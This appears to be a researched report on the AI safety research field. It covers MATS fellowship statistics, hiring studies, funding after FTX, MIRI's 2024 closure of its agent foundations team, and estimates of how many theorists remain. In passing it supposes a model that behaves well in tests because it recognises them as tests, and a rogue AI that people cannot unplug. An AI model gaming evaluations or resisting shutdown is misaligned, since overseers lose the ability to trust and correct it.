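MATS started in late 2021 under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. By early 2026 it had about 446 alumni, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with MATS co-director Ryan Kidd. Fellows receive a stipend, housing and an office, usually in Berkeley, and spend 10 to 12 weeks on a project under a mentor. The name originally stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security.

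MATS selects mentors and the mentors select fellows, so the number of places for theory research depends on how many theorists offer to mentor. At least five of the mentors announced for winter 2022–23, when the programme was called SERI MATS, were theorists: Soares, Kosoy, John Wentworth, Andrew Critch and Stuart Armstrong. Of these five, only Wentworth was a mentor in summer 2023 and only Kosoy in winter 2023–24. The new mentors that winter included Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland, who work on singular learning theory, so the decline was sharper in agent foundations than in alignment theory as a whole.

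| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Theory and related work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | At least 5 theorists among the announced mentors |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | Some agent foundations; a third of projects on evaluations and demonstrations, a fifth on the inner workings of models |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | About 20 | 52% of final talks on interpretability |
| Summer 2024 | About 90 | 40 | A conceptual stream led by a former MIRI researcher |
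| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | "AI agency" track: 10 fellows (13%) and 6 mentors (16%) |
| Summer 2026 | 126 offers | About 100 | 36 offers (29%) to people who had chosen Theory, often with other tracks |

None of these figures covers agent foundations alone. The closest is MATS's 13% for winter 2024–25, which also includes research on cooperation between AI systems, how AI could learn human values, and "shard theory", an account of how trained systems come to have values. Agent foundations' share was therefore probably well below 13%.

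The low share arose mainly because few theorists offered to mentor, not because MATS turned them away. MATS accepted 6 of the 15 people who applied to mentor in the agency track, or 40%, compared with 44% of all applicants and 29% of those in interpretability. In *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, Rocket, Gil and colleagues reported turning down only about two of the people who had offered to mentor that summer.

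In 2024, MATS had 12 advisers rate potential mentors, and only one of them worked on agent foundations. Almost every applicant had at least three reviewers, so most ratings of a theorist who applied probably came from people outside the field. MATS tried to correct for this by paying particular attention to specialists' ratings in neglected areas. In agent foundations, that meant relying heavily on one person's opinion, as Open Philanthropy had done with MIRI.

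By summer 2026 MATS had a separate Theory track, which it says is for problems that experiments alone may not solve. The track also covers the theory of interpretability and the welfare of AI systems. Thirty-six Theory applicants received offers, but applicants could choose several tracks, so some of them may have joined experimental projects. Percentages calculated from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* show that mentors ranked 33% of the Theory applicants who reached the final stage as suitable, against 23% for the Empirical track. But only 48% of the ranked Theory applicants received an offer, compared with 73% in the Empirical track. Theory mentors may have found more good candidates than they had places for, although the overlap between tracks makes this uncertain.

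The theory streams were small and varied. In summer 2026, Demski offered fellows a weekly hour alone with him and a two-hour group meeting, and expected to settle on a topic with each of them by the second week. He judged candidates roughly by their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill, since someone with no philosophical skill might prove theorems without seeing which were worth proving. ARC wanted strong mathematicians for its work on explaining neural networks, and had them work in its office. Kosoy taught her learning-theoretic programme in an earlier cohort. She wrote in *Agent foundations track in MATS* that one of her first fellows by then had a long-term position working on it. In summer 2024, Sahil K, formerly of MIRI, and Sophie Libkind of the Topos Institute supervised more conceptual work. One of their fellows was still developing that work when MATS profiled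 him in *Matthew Farr*.

The experimental "megastream" of 2026 was much larger. MATS describes an opening session at which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organisations pitched projects. Fellows had about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. They usually finished with a first-author or joint first-author paper, and often went on to jobs at those organisations.

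### What a short fellowship rewards

MATS fellows in summer 2023 had eight weeks for research. Halfway through, each submitted a plan that named a risk from AI, explained how the project would reduce it and set out specific, measurable steps. At the end they gave a ten-minute talk. MATS then accepted 25 of the 33 who applied to continue, based mainly on their mentor's endorsement, the grade for their plan and whether they had won outside funding.

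An experimenter can write such a plan because the steps of an experiment are mostly known in advance. A theorist still looking for the right definition of trust cannot predict how long that will take, and after eight weeks may have only a list of definitions that fail. That list can be real progress, but it is hard to show why in ten minutes.

Finding work also depended on finished output. At the end of the summer programme, 75% of fellows still considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in alignment. The figure was over 60% the following winter, according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues. Mentors that winter thought 77% of their fellows could write a first-author paper for a top conference and 41% could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team. Both are easier to achieve with experimental work, since the leading machine learning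 conferences and the companies' safety teams mostly want results about trained models.

Admissions favoured skills that were easy to test. For winter 2023–24, MATS paid an outside company to give programming tests to some applicants for experimental streams. Of the fellows it accepted, 40% had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants. Theory mentors could still set their own questions. One asked whether a Bayesian expected-utility maximiser is the right concept for a generally powerful intelligence, which takes a theorist to mark. An interpretability mentor asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem and show their progress, which many more people could assess.

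A short fellowship can still produce theory, particularly theory close to machine learning. The summer 2023 cohort's papers include a mathematical study of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking the real goal when someone optimises for it. The study gives a geometric explanation of why this happens in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by earning rewards, and derives a rule for stopping training before it happens. It had the advantage of starting from an established formal model, which much of agent foundations lacks.

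MATS had about 60 fellows, compared with an estimated 500 technical researchers in all of AI safety, and its staff worried that backing too many mentors of one kind could change what the field worked on. After the winter cohort they planned to reduce the dominance of interpretability, but the new areas they planned to support were in AI governance, and they also intended to screen more applicants for programming ability.

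### What employers wanted in 2024

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS staff held 31 interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others about which kinds of people AI safety needed. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues sorted researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next. Connectors link theory to experiment or open new directions. Amplifiers know enough to do research but contribute most by managing people and projects.

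| Employer | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research, as funders saw it | Iterators | Connectors |

The companies needed people to run their long lists of planned experiments. Small organisations usually existed to pursue the idea of their founder, a Connector, and had little use for another. One interviewee, asked whether their organisation could use another "big ideas" person, said there were plenty about and most of their ideas weren't very good. Universities valued Connectors more, especially those who could relate current models to older research on AI, but they too mostly wanted Iterators.

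The study describes most Connectors as able to design and run experiments themselves, using theory to decide which ones are worth running. Its examples include Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger. The classification has no category for someone like Altair, who proves theorems and runs no experiments. If employers had little interest in Connectors, they were probably even less interested in him.

The study also explains why few organisations trained Connectors. An Iterator needs technical ability, a problem and some colleagues, and can be useful fairly soon. A Connector has to absorb many competing ideas and discuss them at length with experienced researchers, who have little time, and may produce almost nothing meanwhile. Identifying a good Connector usually took several experts weeks of conversation, whereas a manager could compare Iterators by their publications or their times on the same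 programming test. The study found that more aspiring Connectors applied to programmes than employers wanted, and suggested that the field was attracting too many inexperienced ones.

All of MATS's interviews were anonymous, and it published a "distilled consensus" without saying how many interviewees held each view. Employers described their own vacancies, and most of them did experimental work. Their answers are good evidence about where a newcomer could find a job in 2024, but much weaker evidence about which research would most reduce the risks of AI, because nobody reported vacancies for research agendas that had no employer.

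### The shortage of senior mentors in 2025

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman conducted 23 more interviews for MATS, with hiring managers, research leads and funders. He found that organisations had plenty of able junior applicants but too few senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher could guide only a few juniors well, so employers looked for people who could already work with little supervision, and some couldn't hire more even when they had the money.

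Supervising a MATS fellow for three months is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee, and MATS pays for the fellow. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor and together wanted 223 fellows, when MATS had room for 80. For the following summer, 115 people applied to mentor. Even so, 95% of mentors in winter 2023–24 said that taking one more fellow would slow their own projects.

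The shortage affected hiring as well as teaching. Employers relied most on the word of a trusted researcher who had worked with the candidate, and gave ordinary academic references little weight. Newcomers to agent foundations had only a few possible referees, whom employers might not know, while newcomers to experimental work could look for one among dozens of mentors.

Organisations still mostly wanted Iterators, but a majority of the technical ones expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, because AI would do more of the routine work of running experiments. They also expected to need fewer junior people for technical tasks within two to five years, and more people with research taste, the ability to tell which problems are worth pursuing. Teichman suggested that training people to set new agendas might be worth more than training more people to follow existing ones.

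That would be good news for theorists if it came true, but it is a forecast by an unstated number of organisations. MATS published no list of the interviewees and called the results a synthesis of impressions. Some of the 23 worked in government, policy or funding, so the majority came from an even smaller group. The 2025 study also defined Connectors more broadly than the 2024 one, as people who create entirely new research paradigms, and an employer could want more of them without wanting a pure theorist. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally checked, but that AI companies were now looking for something between a Connector and an Iterator.

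### Money after FTX

Early in 2022 the Future Fund, financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began making large grants for AI safety and other causes. It seemed to give the field a second major funder alongside Open Philanthropy. In November FTX went bankrupt and the fund collapsed. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation Good Ventures supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, later wrote that FTX's arrival had felt like the start of a wider funding base, and that after FTX was gone he had become preoccupied with the lack of one.

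Training programmes ran short of money too. MATS could not afford all the fellows its mentors wanted in either summer 2023 or the following winter. It cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, partly because former fellows said they would have come for less. The savings paid for about 18 more places. During the winter programme, fellows came to see funding as a larger obstacle to an alignment career.

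In 2024 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, announced that Good Ventures would stop funding a few research and charity areas and by default would not enter new ones. The areas being dropped made up less than 5% of its yearly grants, and it planned to keep increasing its giving in the main fields it already supported. But Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for grants that would take up much of Good Ventures' limited attention, and warned that depending so heavily on one funder was a structural risk. In October 2025 Good Ventures reopened some of the areas it had left, including research on whether AI systems could matter morally.

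The announcement did not mention agent foundations, and readers who tried to work out which areas had lost support did not name it either, so the announcement is poor evidence of a decision against theory. It more likely affected theory indirectly. A grant to a lone theorist is small but takes time to evaluate and explain, so a funder with limited attention has reason to prefer larger grants in subjects it already understands.

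In the 2024 interviews, funders of independent researchers said there were enough talented applicants. They wanted more proposals on a few established directions, such as those in Open Philanthropy's published calls, instead of many speculative new agendas. MATS acknowledged that its choice of mentors depended partly on what its funders preferred. It largely agreed with them, but was looking for other donors so it could support more speculative work.

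Theorists without an employer could still apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals, or to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Neither could easily replace a large funder. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit behind the online forum LessWrong, had worked for years on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, another scheme to bring in new donors. He complained that Open Philanthropy had declined to support this work and discouraged him from doing it. Moskovitz accepted much of the responsibility for the lost time.

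Theory had difficulty attracting money even though it was cheaper than experimental work. In autumn 2026 MATS offered each fellow a stipend of $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing. A theorist needs little of the computing money, so the same budget could support more theorists than experimentalists.

### Whether theory was worth more people

Many in the field also doubted that more people should work on theory. When a reader objected that tests of current models had crowded out more speculative projects in summer 2023, MATS replied that work which frequently "touches reality" often had the highest expected value. MATS supported other approaches mainly in case the field needed to change direction.

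The belief that little time was left also counted against slow theoretical work, but experiments were not the only alternative. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, a theorist argued that one more person would do more good by slowing AI down than by joining the field, and continued with theory only because it suited their abilities. Short timelines favour experiments over theory only if what researchers learn from today's models still applies to much more capable ones.

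In *Abram Demski*, MATS's profile of his research stream, Demski argues, however, that a safety technique is only as good as the argument that it is safe, and that researchers need to track the assumptions behind that argument. Observations of intelligent agents are especially hard to generalise from because agents can act in ways that break an otherwise reliable pattern. For example, a model might behave well in a thousand tests because it recognises them as tests.

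Altair goes further in his August 2025 essay, *Agent foundations*. He accepts that experiments on existing models help with other questions, such as how those models work and how they are dangerous. But he wants to understand powerful agents, which don't exist yet and which he thinks would be too dangerous to build for an experiment. In chemistry, everyday observations fit many possible laws of matter, so scientists need experiments to choose between them. With AI, he argues, people already know the underlying laws, namely the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms. They don't know what follows from those laws, such as how many AI systems would seek power whatever their goals. He believes researchers already have enough experience of agents to work this out.

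Altair thinks Charles Babbage's contemporaries could have invented the theory of computation without knowing anything about transistors, but that Archimedes could not have, because he had never seen anything to suggest the idea of a computing machine. People worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before building useful quantum computers. He hopes that agent foundations could make similar progress if it had as many researchers as cosmology or nuclear physics.

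In the long comment beneath the essay, the critic, who does not work in AI safety, disputed the claim that no more data is needed, arguing that nobody knows how far the systems that matter are agents. People behave like agents in some respects and not in others, and the critic thought finding out which was perhaps the most important thing a theory of agency could do. Soares himself had written that the first powerful artificial minds would probably have no clearly separate goal. If so, a theory of agents with clearly separate goals might fail to describe AI systems when they first became dangerous.

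The critic also thought theorists took too much encouragement from physics, where a few compact laws explain a great deal. The critic argued that people in messier fields, such as sociology and investing, learn more from many local trials, and quoted the AI researcher Richard Ngo in support. Ngo replied that he had since changed his mind and now thought people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics.

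Altair narrowed the disagreement in his replies. By "experiments" he had meant things like training a neural network, not all contact with reality. He worried constantly about whether his assumptions matched the world, and he wanted a theory that could make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After more than three years he had no such theory, and he said he would not be surprised if it took a few more. Another commenter compared the field to string theory and asked to see a prediction. A third offered one loose link to current models, a report that training a model on data resembling an idealised prediction problem later made it better at predicting text.

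The critic reasonably demands that theory have some bearing on real systems, and Altair accepts this as the eventual goal, but they disagree about how long a theorist should have to meet it. As Altair says, a theory can take years to become testable. That is also true of mistaken theories, and until they can be tested, outsiders can hardly tell them from sound ones. A funder who accepted all of his arguments would still have to decide which theorists to support.

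## MIRI closes its agent foundations team in 2024

MIRI had employed agent foundations researchers for about ten years before it parted with the whole team in June 2024. Its leaders no longer expected this kind of research to produce results in time. MIRI had enough money to keep the team, and it still believed that somebody would have to solve the alignment problem.

### The strategy of January 2024

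MIRI changed direction during 2023, and Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, explained the change in January 2024. MIRI would try to persuade the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until researchers understood such systems far better and governments could keep them from careless or malicious people. It would also explain the danger to a wide audience, mainly to support the policy work. MIRI would keep funding research, but policy and communications would probably take priority.

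Bourgon's case rested on how little time MIRI thought was left. In autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll on when AI would match all human abilities. Their median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one outlier at 52. Theorists had already spent more than nine years on the Löbian obstacle. MIRI thought the rest of the field was doing no better, because most alignment researchers seemed to be working on side issues or assuming away the hardest part.

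MIRI didn't have much hope of a halt either. Bourgon wrote that policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of looked even less likely to succeed. In 2023, GPT-4 had proved more capable than some at MIRI expected, which made slow research look less promising. Policy work looked more promising than before because politicians and the public had taken warnings about AI more seriously than expected. Bourgon attended a Senate forum that December. According to Harlan Stewart, who had just joined MIRI's communications team, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened it by asking everyone for their probability that AI would lead to a doomsday scenario.

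Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the new priorities. In a footnote to the strategy, one dissenter argued that research would be MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and suggested using its experience in agent foundations to develop theory that regulators could apply. A reader outside MIRI predicted that the organization would gain little political influence but would succeed in discouraging people from technical research.

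The strategy gave no sign that MIRI was about to close its oldest research programme. Bourgon wrote that MIRI was continuing its alignment research and expanding the research team. In April, Stewart wrote that MIRI was still supporting "various technical research programs". He also announced a new team for technical AI governance, which studies how regulators could check and enforce limits on AI. The team had two members, and MIRI hoped to have five to eight by the end of the year.

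### The decision and the alternatives

By then MIRI was discussing the future of its agent foundations team. Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the decision process, and then applying for grants and looking for work, took up much of his research time in the first half of 2024.

MIRI (2024) announced the closure in its monthly newsletter on June 14. Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but as AI advanced they had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results soon enough, and had turned to other priorities. Because Soares, Yudkowsky and Bourgon now controlled separate research budgets, a team whose sponsors lost interest had few other sources of funding inside MIRI.

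MIRI's senior leaders considered at least two ways to keep the team. One was to give it a new focus, which they didn't specify but which may have been the dissenter's proposal of theory for regulators. The other was fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity handles the money and paperwork for a group that runs itself. MIRI already had a similar arrangement with AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI might develop. The theorists would have become an independent group with funds that could be spent only on their work. MIRI decided that parting ways "made the most sense" and gave no reason for rejecting either option.

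A shortage of money doesn't explain the decision. At the end of 2024 MIRI expected to have $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, after spending about $5.6 million that year. It had cancelled a planned fundraiser because it didn't urgently need one. Fiscal sponsorship would have cost MIRI less than keeping the team on staff, since other donors could have paid the researchers. But it would still have taken some of the leaders' attention and tied the theorists' reputation to MIRI's political campaign.

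### Why drop the research if you want a halt?

MIRI had said the research was too slow. But if MIRI achieved a halt, people would need to use the extra time for research that could not otherwise be finished. One reader of the announcement on LessWrong therefore asked why MIRI would not at least host work on problems it thought someone had to solve. The same reader wondered how Garrabrant and Demski would support themselves, and whether an organisation that wanted to ban research into machine intelligence should still be called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

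Another reader suggested maximising the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of progress on alignment. On this view, a year's delay is worth nothing if nobody learns anything useful about alignment during it. An organisation can still reasonably specialise in securing the delay, but it depends on other people to do the research.

Rob Bensinger, of MIRI's communications team, replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more. It was open both to projects that would be valuable only if a halt happened and to projects that would help without one. Its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep paying for it themselves. Bensinger personally thought it was better for the world that the work existed.

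His answer is consistent, but it gives a different reason from the one in the announcement. If MIRI would fund research that needed a halt to succeed, it could not have closed the team only because the work was slow. The leaders must also have doubted that the work would succeed with more time, or thought that other research would make better use of that time. They did not publish an assessment of the team's results to support that judgment, although one reader asked for a postmortem, so outsiders knew only that two people familiar with the work had lost faith in it.

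Soares and Yudkowsky also had a reason to expect little from today's theorists, even during a long halt. They believed that people at their present level of intelligence should not attempt alignment at all. They thought humanity should use the time to make people smarter, for example by running human minds on computers, and leave alignment to those smarter people. The reader who had asked about the halt anticipated this reply and said that the smarter people would surely want as much earlier work as possible to build on.

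That is a fair point, though much cleverer researchers might redo in weeks what took their predecessors years. The plan is weaker if the halt is short or breaks down early, because there would be no enhanced researchers and only people who had kept doing the work could continue it.

One of the team's outside supporters at first thought the closure was a very bad move and drafted an open letter against it, arguing that the research might prove critical. After talking more with the team, the supporter decided that the theorists would be better off in their own organisation, where they could raise money, choose their research and control their budget instead of working for people who did not believe in their work. A reader added that MIRI could now take more political risks without harming the theorists, who might win grants from funders that disliked MIRI's politics.

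These are good arguments for a separate organisation, but no such organisation existed when the team left. The supporter had spent a few weeks advising the researchers and looking for a fiscal sponsor, and expected this to work for most of them. The researchers had not agreed on a leader or a shared agenda. The supporter and another reader thought it would be a mistake to force one on them, and favoured an umbrella organisation where each researcher could follow their own ideas. They had that freedom as soon as they left, but still had to find funding and an institution.

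### Where the researchers went

MIRI's announcement named only Garrabrant. MIRI's *Our Team* page, still online in December 2024 but years out of date, also lists Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Benya Fallenstein among the research staff. It doesn't show who was still there when the team closed, and Fallenstein's later career is unclear.

| Researcher | Training | Latest known position | Work since mid-2024 |
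|---|---|---|---|
| Abram Demski | Computer science | Research scientist at AFFINE | When one agent can trust another |
| Sam Eisenstat | Pure mathematics | Unclear | A theory of how concepts form |
| Scott Garrabrant | Doctorate in mathematics | Unclear; left to work independently | Others build on his theory of cause and time |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Mathematics and logic | Co-founder of the Berkeley Genomics Project | Raising human intelligence |

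Demski and Eisenstat lost an employer but continued their research, while Benson-Tilsen left the field. There is less evidence about what Garrabrant did next. *Factored space models*, which appeared in December 2024, builds on his finite factored sets, a method for inferring which events come before others from how they depend on each other. The newer theory is meant to handle causes at different levels of description, such as an object's position and the pixels in a picture of it. The paper shows that his ideas are still in use, but not where he works or how he supports himself.

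### Demski's work on trust

A little over a month after losing his job, Demski had no new funding. People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to keep doing roughly the same research, and he decided to stop worrying about money for a while and return to that work. He opened an account on Patreon, a website where supporters make regular payments. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he wrote that he would much rather have many small supporters than keep justifying his work in grant applications. A reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at his highest level, then $50, to make up a salary. He added a $500 level, and someone promptly signed up for it.

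Demski did find more stable support. According to his *Understanding trust project update* (2026), he obtained grants and donations in 2025 that paid for his research that year and the next, and in January 2026 he began looking for money for 2027. MATS still listed him as independent in April 2026, but by November, after about two years without an institution, it listed him as a research scientist at AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, which was set up after MIRI's team closed.

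He still works mainly on tiling, and in *Seeking Collaborators* he invited others to join him. He hopes the results will show when AI systems would choose to keep their safety-relevant properties and when people would be justified in trusting an AI system.

*Understanding Trust*, which Demski co-wrote, treats self-modification as a separate kind of action with known and certain effects. But a real agent's ordinary actions can also modify it. For example, a robot that moves a heavy box might damage the computer it runs on. Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust*, therefore assumes that the agent thinks every action has some chance of disrupting its reasoning. He calls this an incremental improvement.

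Demski has taught more openly since leaving MIRI. In spring 2025 he ran a project with four mentees through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. Two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, became co-authors of *Understanding Trust*. The weekly meetings continued after the project ended, and others were free to join. He recorded most of them to explain his research publicly, but he disliked listening to himself so much that by January 2026 he had put only two of the videos online. In November 2025 he also published a post every day, on many subjects he had long meant to write about.

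He has moved slightly towards experiments too. If the theory succeeds, he expects it to produce advice for engineers who build language models and similar systems. In the meantime he tries to guess that advice and suggest machine learning research based on it. In early 2026 he found someone interested in testing some of these ideas.

### Eisenstat's theory of condensation

Demski's greatest hope for the near future is a theory by his former colleague Eisenstat. In *Condensation: a theory of concepts*, Eisenstat asks what makes one way of dividing the world into concepts better than another. The usual mathematical approach to summarising data is compression, which means finding the shortest code that can reconstruct all of it. The best codes tend to be unreadable and have to be unpacked before they are useful. Eisenstat instead looks for a way to arrange data so that someone can answer particular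 questions while consulting as little of it as possible.

Demski's *Condensation* (2025), a long review of the theory, explains this with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The only aim is to minimize the amount of text the clerk fetches.

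Suppose one question is about fluid mechanics and another about population dynamics, and both answers rely on differential equations. The shared mathematics fills 30 pages, the rest of the fluid mechanics 50 and the rest of the population dynamics 40. The clerk would have to fetch this many pages:

| Arrangement | Fluids only | Populations only | Both questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook with everything | 120 | 120 | 120 |
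| Two self-contained notebooks | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Three notebooks, with the shared mathematics separate | 80 | 70 | 120 |

The third arrangement is never worse than the others. It puts differential equations in their own notebook because both subjects need them, so finding this arrangement is, in a sense, discovering a useful concept. If each visitor asked only one question, instead of several at once, the two self-contained notebooks would do just as well.

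In the mathematical version, the answers and the notebooks become random variables, and entropy, the average amount of information in a variable, replaces the page count. The simple score for a set of questions is the total entropy of all the notebook variables needed to answer them. This overcounts, because the clerk always has the differential equations to hand when reading about fluids, so the fluids notebook can rely on them and be shorter. Eisenstat's conditioned score corrects for this by counting only what each variable adds to the more widely shared ones. A result of Claude Shannon's implies that neither score can be lower than the joint entropy of the answers, which is the information they contain together. A condensation is perfect when its conditioned score reaches that limit.

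Repeated tosses of a coin with an unknown bias are a simpler example. The bias affects every toss, so it belongs in a variable that is relevant to all the questions. The remaining randomness in each toss is relevant only to the question about that toss.

Eisenstat proved that any two condensations that come close enough to the ideal must use approximately equivalent variables. Two people who organise the same material well should therefore be able to translate between their concepts, even if they worked separately. This is relevant to a known problem in embedded agency, in which an agent improves its model and its goal refers to things the new model no longer contains. If good concepts can be translated from one model to another, the agent might be able to translate its goal too. Demski hopes the theory will eventually help define agency and alignment in a way that still applies after such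 changes.

The result describes a best case, and some material cannot be organised that well. It also compares ways of answering the same questions, and an AI system might care about different questions from the people who built it. But it is a new theorem on a central problem, by a researcher MIRI had parted with because it did not expect significant results in time. It doesn't prove MIRI wrong, because its significance for safety is still a matter of judgment.

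Former members of the team still help one another. Demski's follow-up, *Condensation and relevance*, came out of conversations with Eisenstat. Another writer later published *A summary of condensation*, which compares the theory with related work and recommends the original paper. Outside readers might never have seen the theory if MIRI's old policy of secrecy had still applied.

### Benson-Tilsen's change of field

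Benson-Tilsen had worked on logical induction before he joined MIRI full time in June 2017. According to Doom Debates' *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025), he spent seven years there, which suggests that he left around when the team closed. He then co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes the genetic engineering of human embryos, eggs or sperm to make future people more intelligent. Benson-Tilsen calls his work "human intelligence enhancement" and says its purpose is still to reduce the risk from AI.

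According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?*, he left alignment research because he concluded that he was not smart enough to solve the problem, and he doubts that anyone now alive is. Soares and Yudkowsky believed something similar, although they spoke of computer simulations of human minds where he chose genetics. He also wants to stop AI development in the meantime, since children born today would take decades to become researchers. Unlike his former colleagues, he probably would not have stayed in agent foundations even if MIRI had kept paying him.

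### What MIRI researches in 2026

MIRI still does some alignment research, but much less than before. Duleba (2026), in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*, told a surprised reader that MIRI had never stopped, because the world will need a technical solution before a halt to AI development can end. She added that most of MIRI's effort now goes into communications and policy.

Nearly all the research MIRI publicises is about governance. In June 2026, *Announcing* (2026) reported that MIRI's Technical Governance Team had six papers accepted for a workshop at a major machine learning conference. That summer the team wrote about how to verify what companies use their computing power for, whether limits based on the computing used in training still make sense, and whether a serious accident would prompt governments to act. MIRI's other recent publications are mostly memos for policymakers and appeals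 to the public, including a collection of Chinese statements on AI governance and an argument that people may not be able to unplug a rogue AI system.

MIRI is also training newcomers again. The Technical Governance Team's *MIRI TGT Blog* has published work from a fellowship and, in September 2026, reading lists and advice for people who want to do similar research. MIRI used the same methods to recruit mathematicians in 2013 and 2014.

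MIRI can now afford to support theorists as well. Its first fundraiser in six years sought $6 million and raised $3.4 million, including matching funds (MIRI, 2025). *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) reported that Dustin Moskovitz had since given $10 million and an anonymous donor $2.9 million, roughly tripling MIRI's reserves. MIRI planned to spend the money on new staff and more ambitious projects, but did not mention reviving the agent foundations team.

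Duleba, by contrast, began studying alignment theory full time in early 2026. She left MIRI on good terms, having run its communications team and helped Yudkowsky with a book on the dangers of AI. She works with John Wentworth on natural abstractions, a theory with aims much like those of condensation. Although she had been a senior engineering manager at Google, she first had to fill many gaps in her knowledge. A few hours of Wentworth's explanations give her about a week of material to study. He has never properly written down much of what he knows, so one of her first tasks is to write it up. When she described the arrangement, she was still waiting to hear whether the Survival and Flourishing Fund would fund it.

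## How many theorists are left

At the end of 2025, roughly 10 to 30 people worked on agent foundations, and perhaps two to five of them worked on the problems that MIRI's team had studied. Nobody keeps a register, so these estimates come from a spreadsheet of organisations and a series of annual catalogues. Their compilers were surveying all of AI safety and could spend only a little time on theory.

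### McAleese's count of September 2025

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated the size of the field from a list of 70 organisations that do technical work. He looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and recent publications, then made "an intuitive guess" at its number of full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one full-time worker or the equivalent in part-time work. He assigned each organisation to a single category. He estimated that the 67 organisations still active had 604 FTEs in total.

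Three of the groups are in the agent foundations category. Dovetail is Altair's research group, CORAL is Kosoy's, and Orthogonal is a small group that tries to write down a safe goal for AI in purely mathematical terms. ARC has its own category, for theoretical research.

| Organisation | FTEs | Running total | Share of 604 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dovetail | 5 | 5 | 0.8% |
| CORAL | 2 | 7 | 1.2% |
| Orthogonal | 1 | 8 | 1.3% |
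| ARC | 4 | 12 | 2.0% |

MIRI's team is on the list with 10 FTEs and a closing date of 2024, so it doesn't count towards the 604. McAleese assumed that each organisation had the same number of staff in every year it existed. His spreadsheet therefore implies that agent foundations had 18 of 522 FTEs (3.4%) in 2023 and 8 of 604 in 2025. On these figures, the speciality lost more than half its people in two years while the rest of AI safety grew.

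### Errors in the count

The estimated fall from 18 to 8 is probably too large, because it depends almost entirely on the guess that MIRI had 10 theorists. The same assumption gives MIRI ten theorists in 2000, when Yudkowsky was its only member. Five known people belonged, or may have belonged, to MIRI's team. Two still work on agent foundations, one has left the field, and the other two are unaccounted for, so agent foundations may have lost between one and three of them through the team's closure.

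When a reader told McAleese that his figure of about 50 FTEs for 2015 was too high, and that 30 would be generous, he agreed and said the error came from assuming that each organization's staff numbers stayed constant. For example, he counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind from the year it was founded. Inflated early figures make growth look slower, so his estimate that technical staff grew by 21% a year may be too low.

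Small groups are also hard to count from outside. McAleese put Dovetail at 5 FTEs, but Altair, who runs it, had earlier given *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) a rough figure of 2, "averaged throughout 2024". Dovetail may have grown since, but if 2 is still right, the agent foundations category shrinks from 8 FTEs to 5. Another reader noticed that McAleese had listed Apart Research, which runs research competitions, twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs. The current list has a single entry of 30, so the correction removed 20 FTEs, more than twice the 8 listed for agent foundations.

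The list leaves out most independent researchers and academics. It has entries for Steven Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, each counted as an organisation of one, but none for Demski, Eisenstat or Wentworth. It also doesn't separately count theorists inside larger organisations, because each organisation has only one category. The UK's AI Security Institute has 50 FTEs under evaluations, but Arb Research estimates that 5 to 10 people there work on asymptotic guarantees, which means trying to prove that a safety method would work given enough data, training time and computing power. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer's group has 8 FTEs under multi-agent alignment, though some of its work is decision theory, which most definitions include in agent foundations. McAleese's whole agent foundations category also has 8 FTEs.

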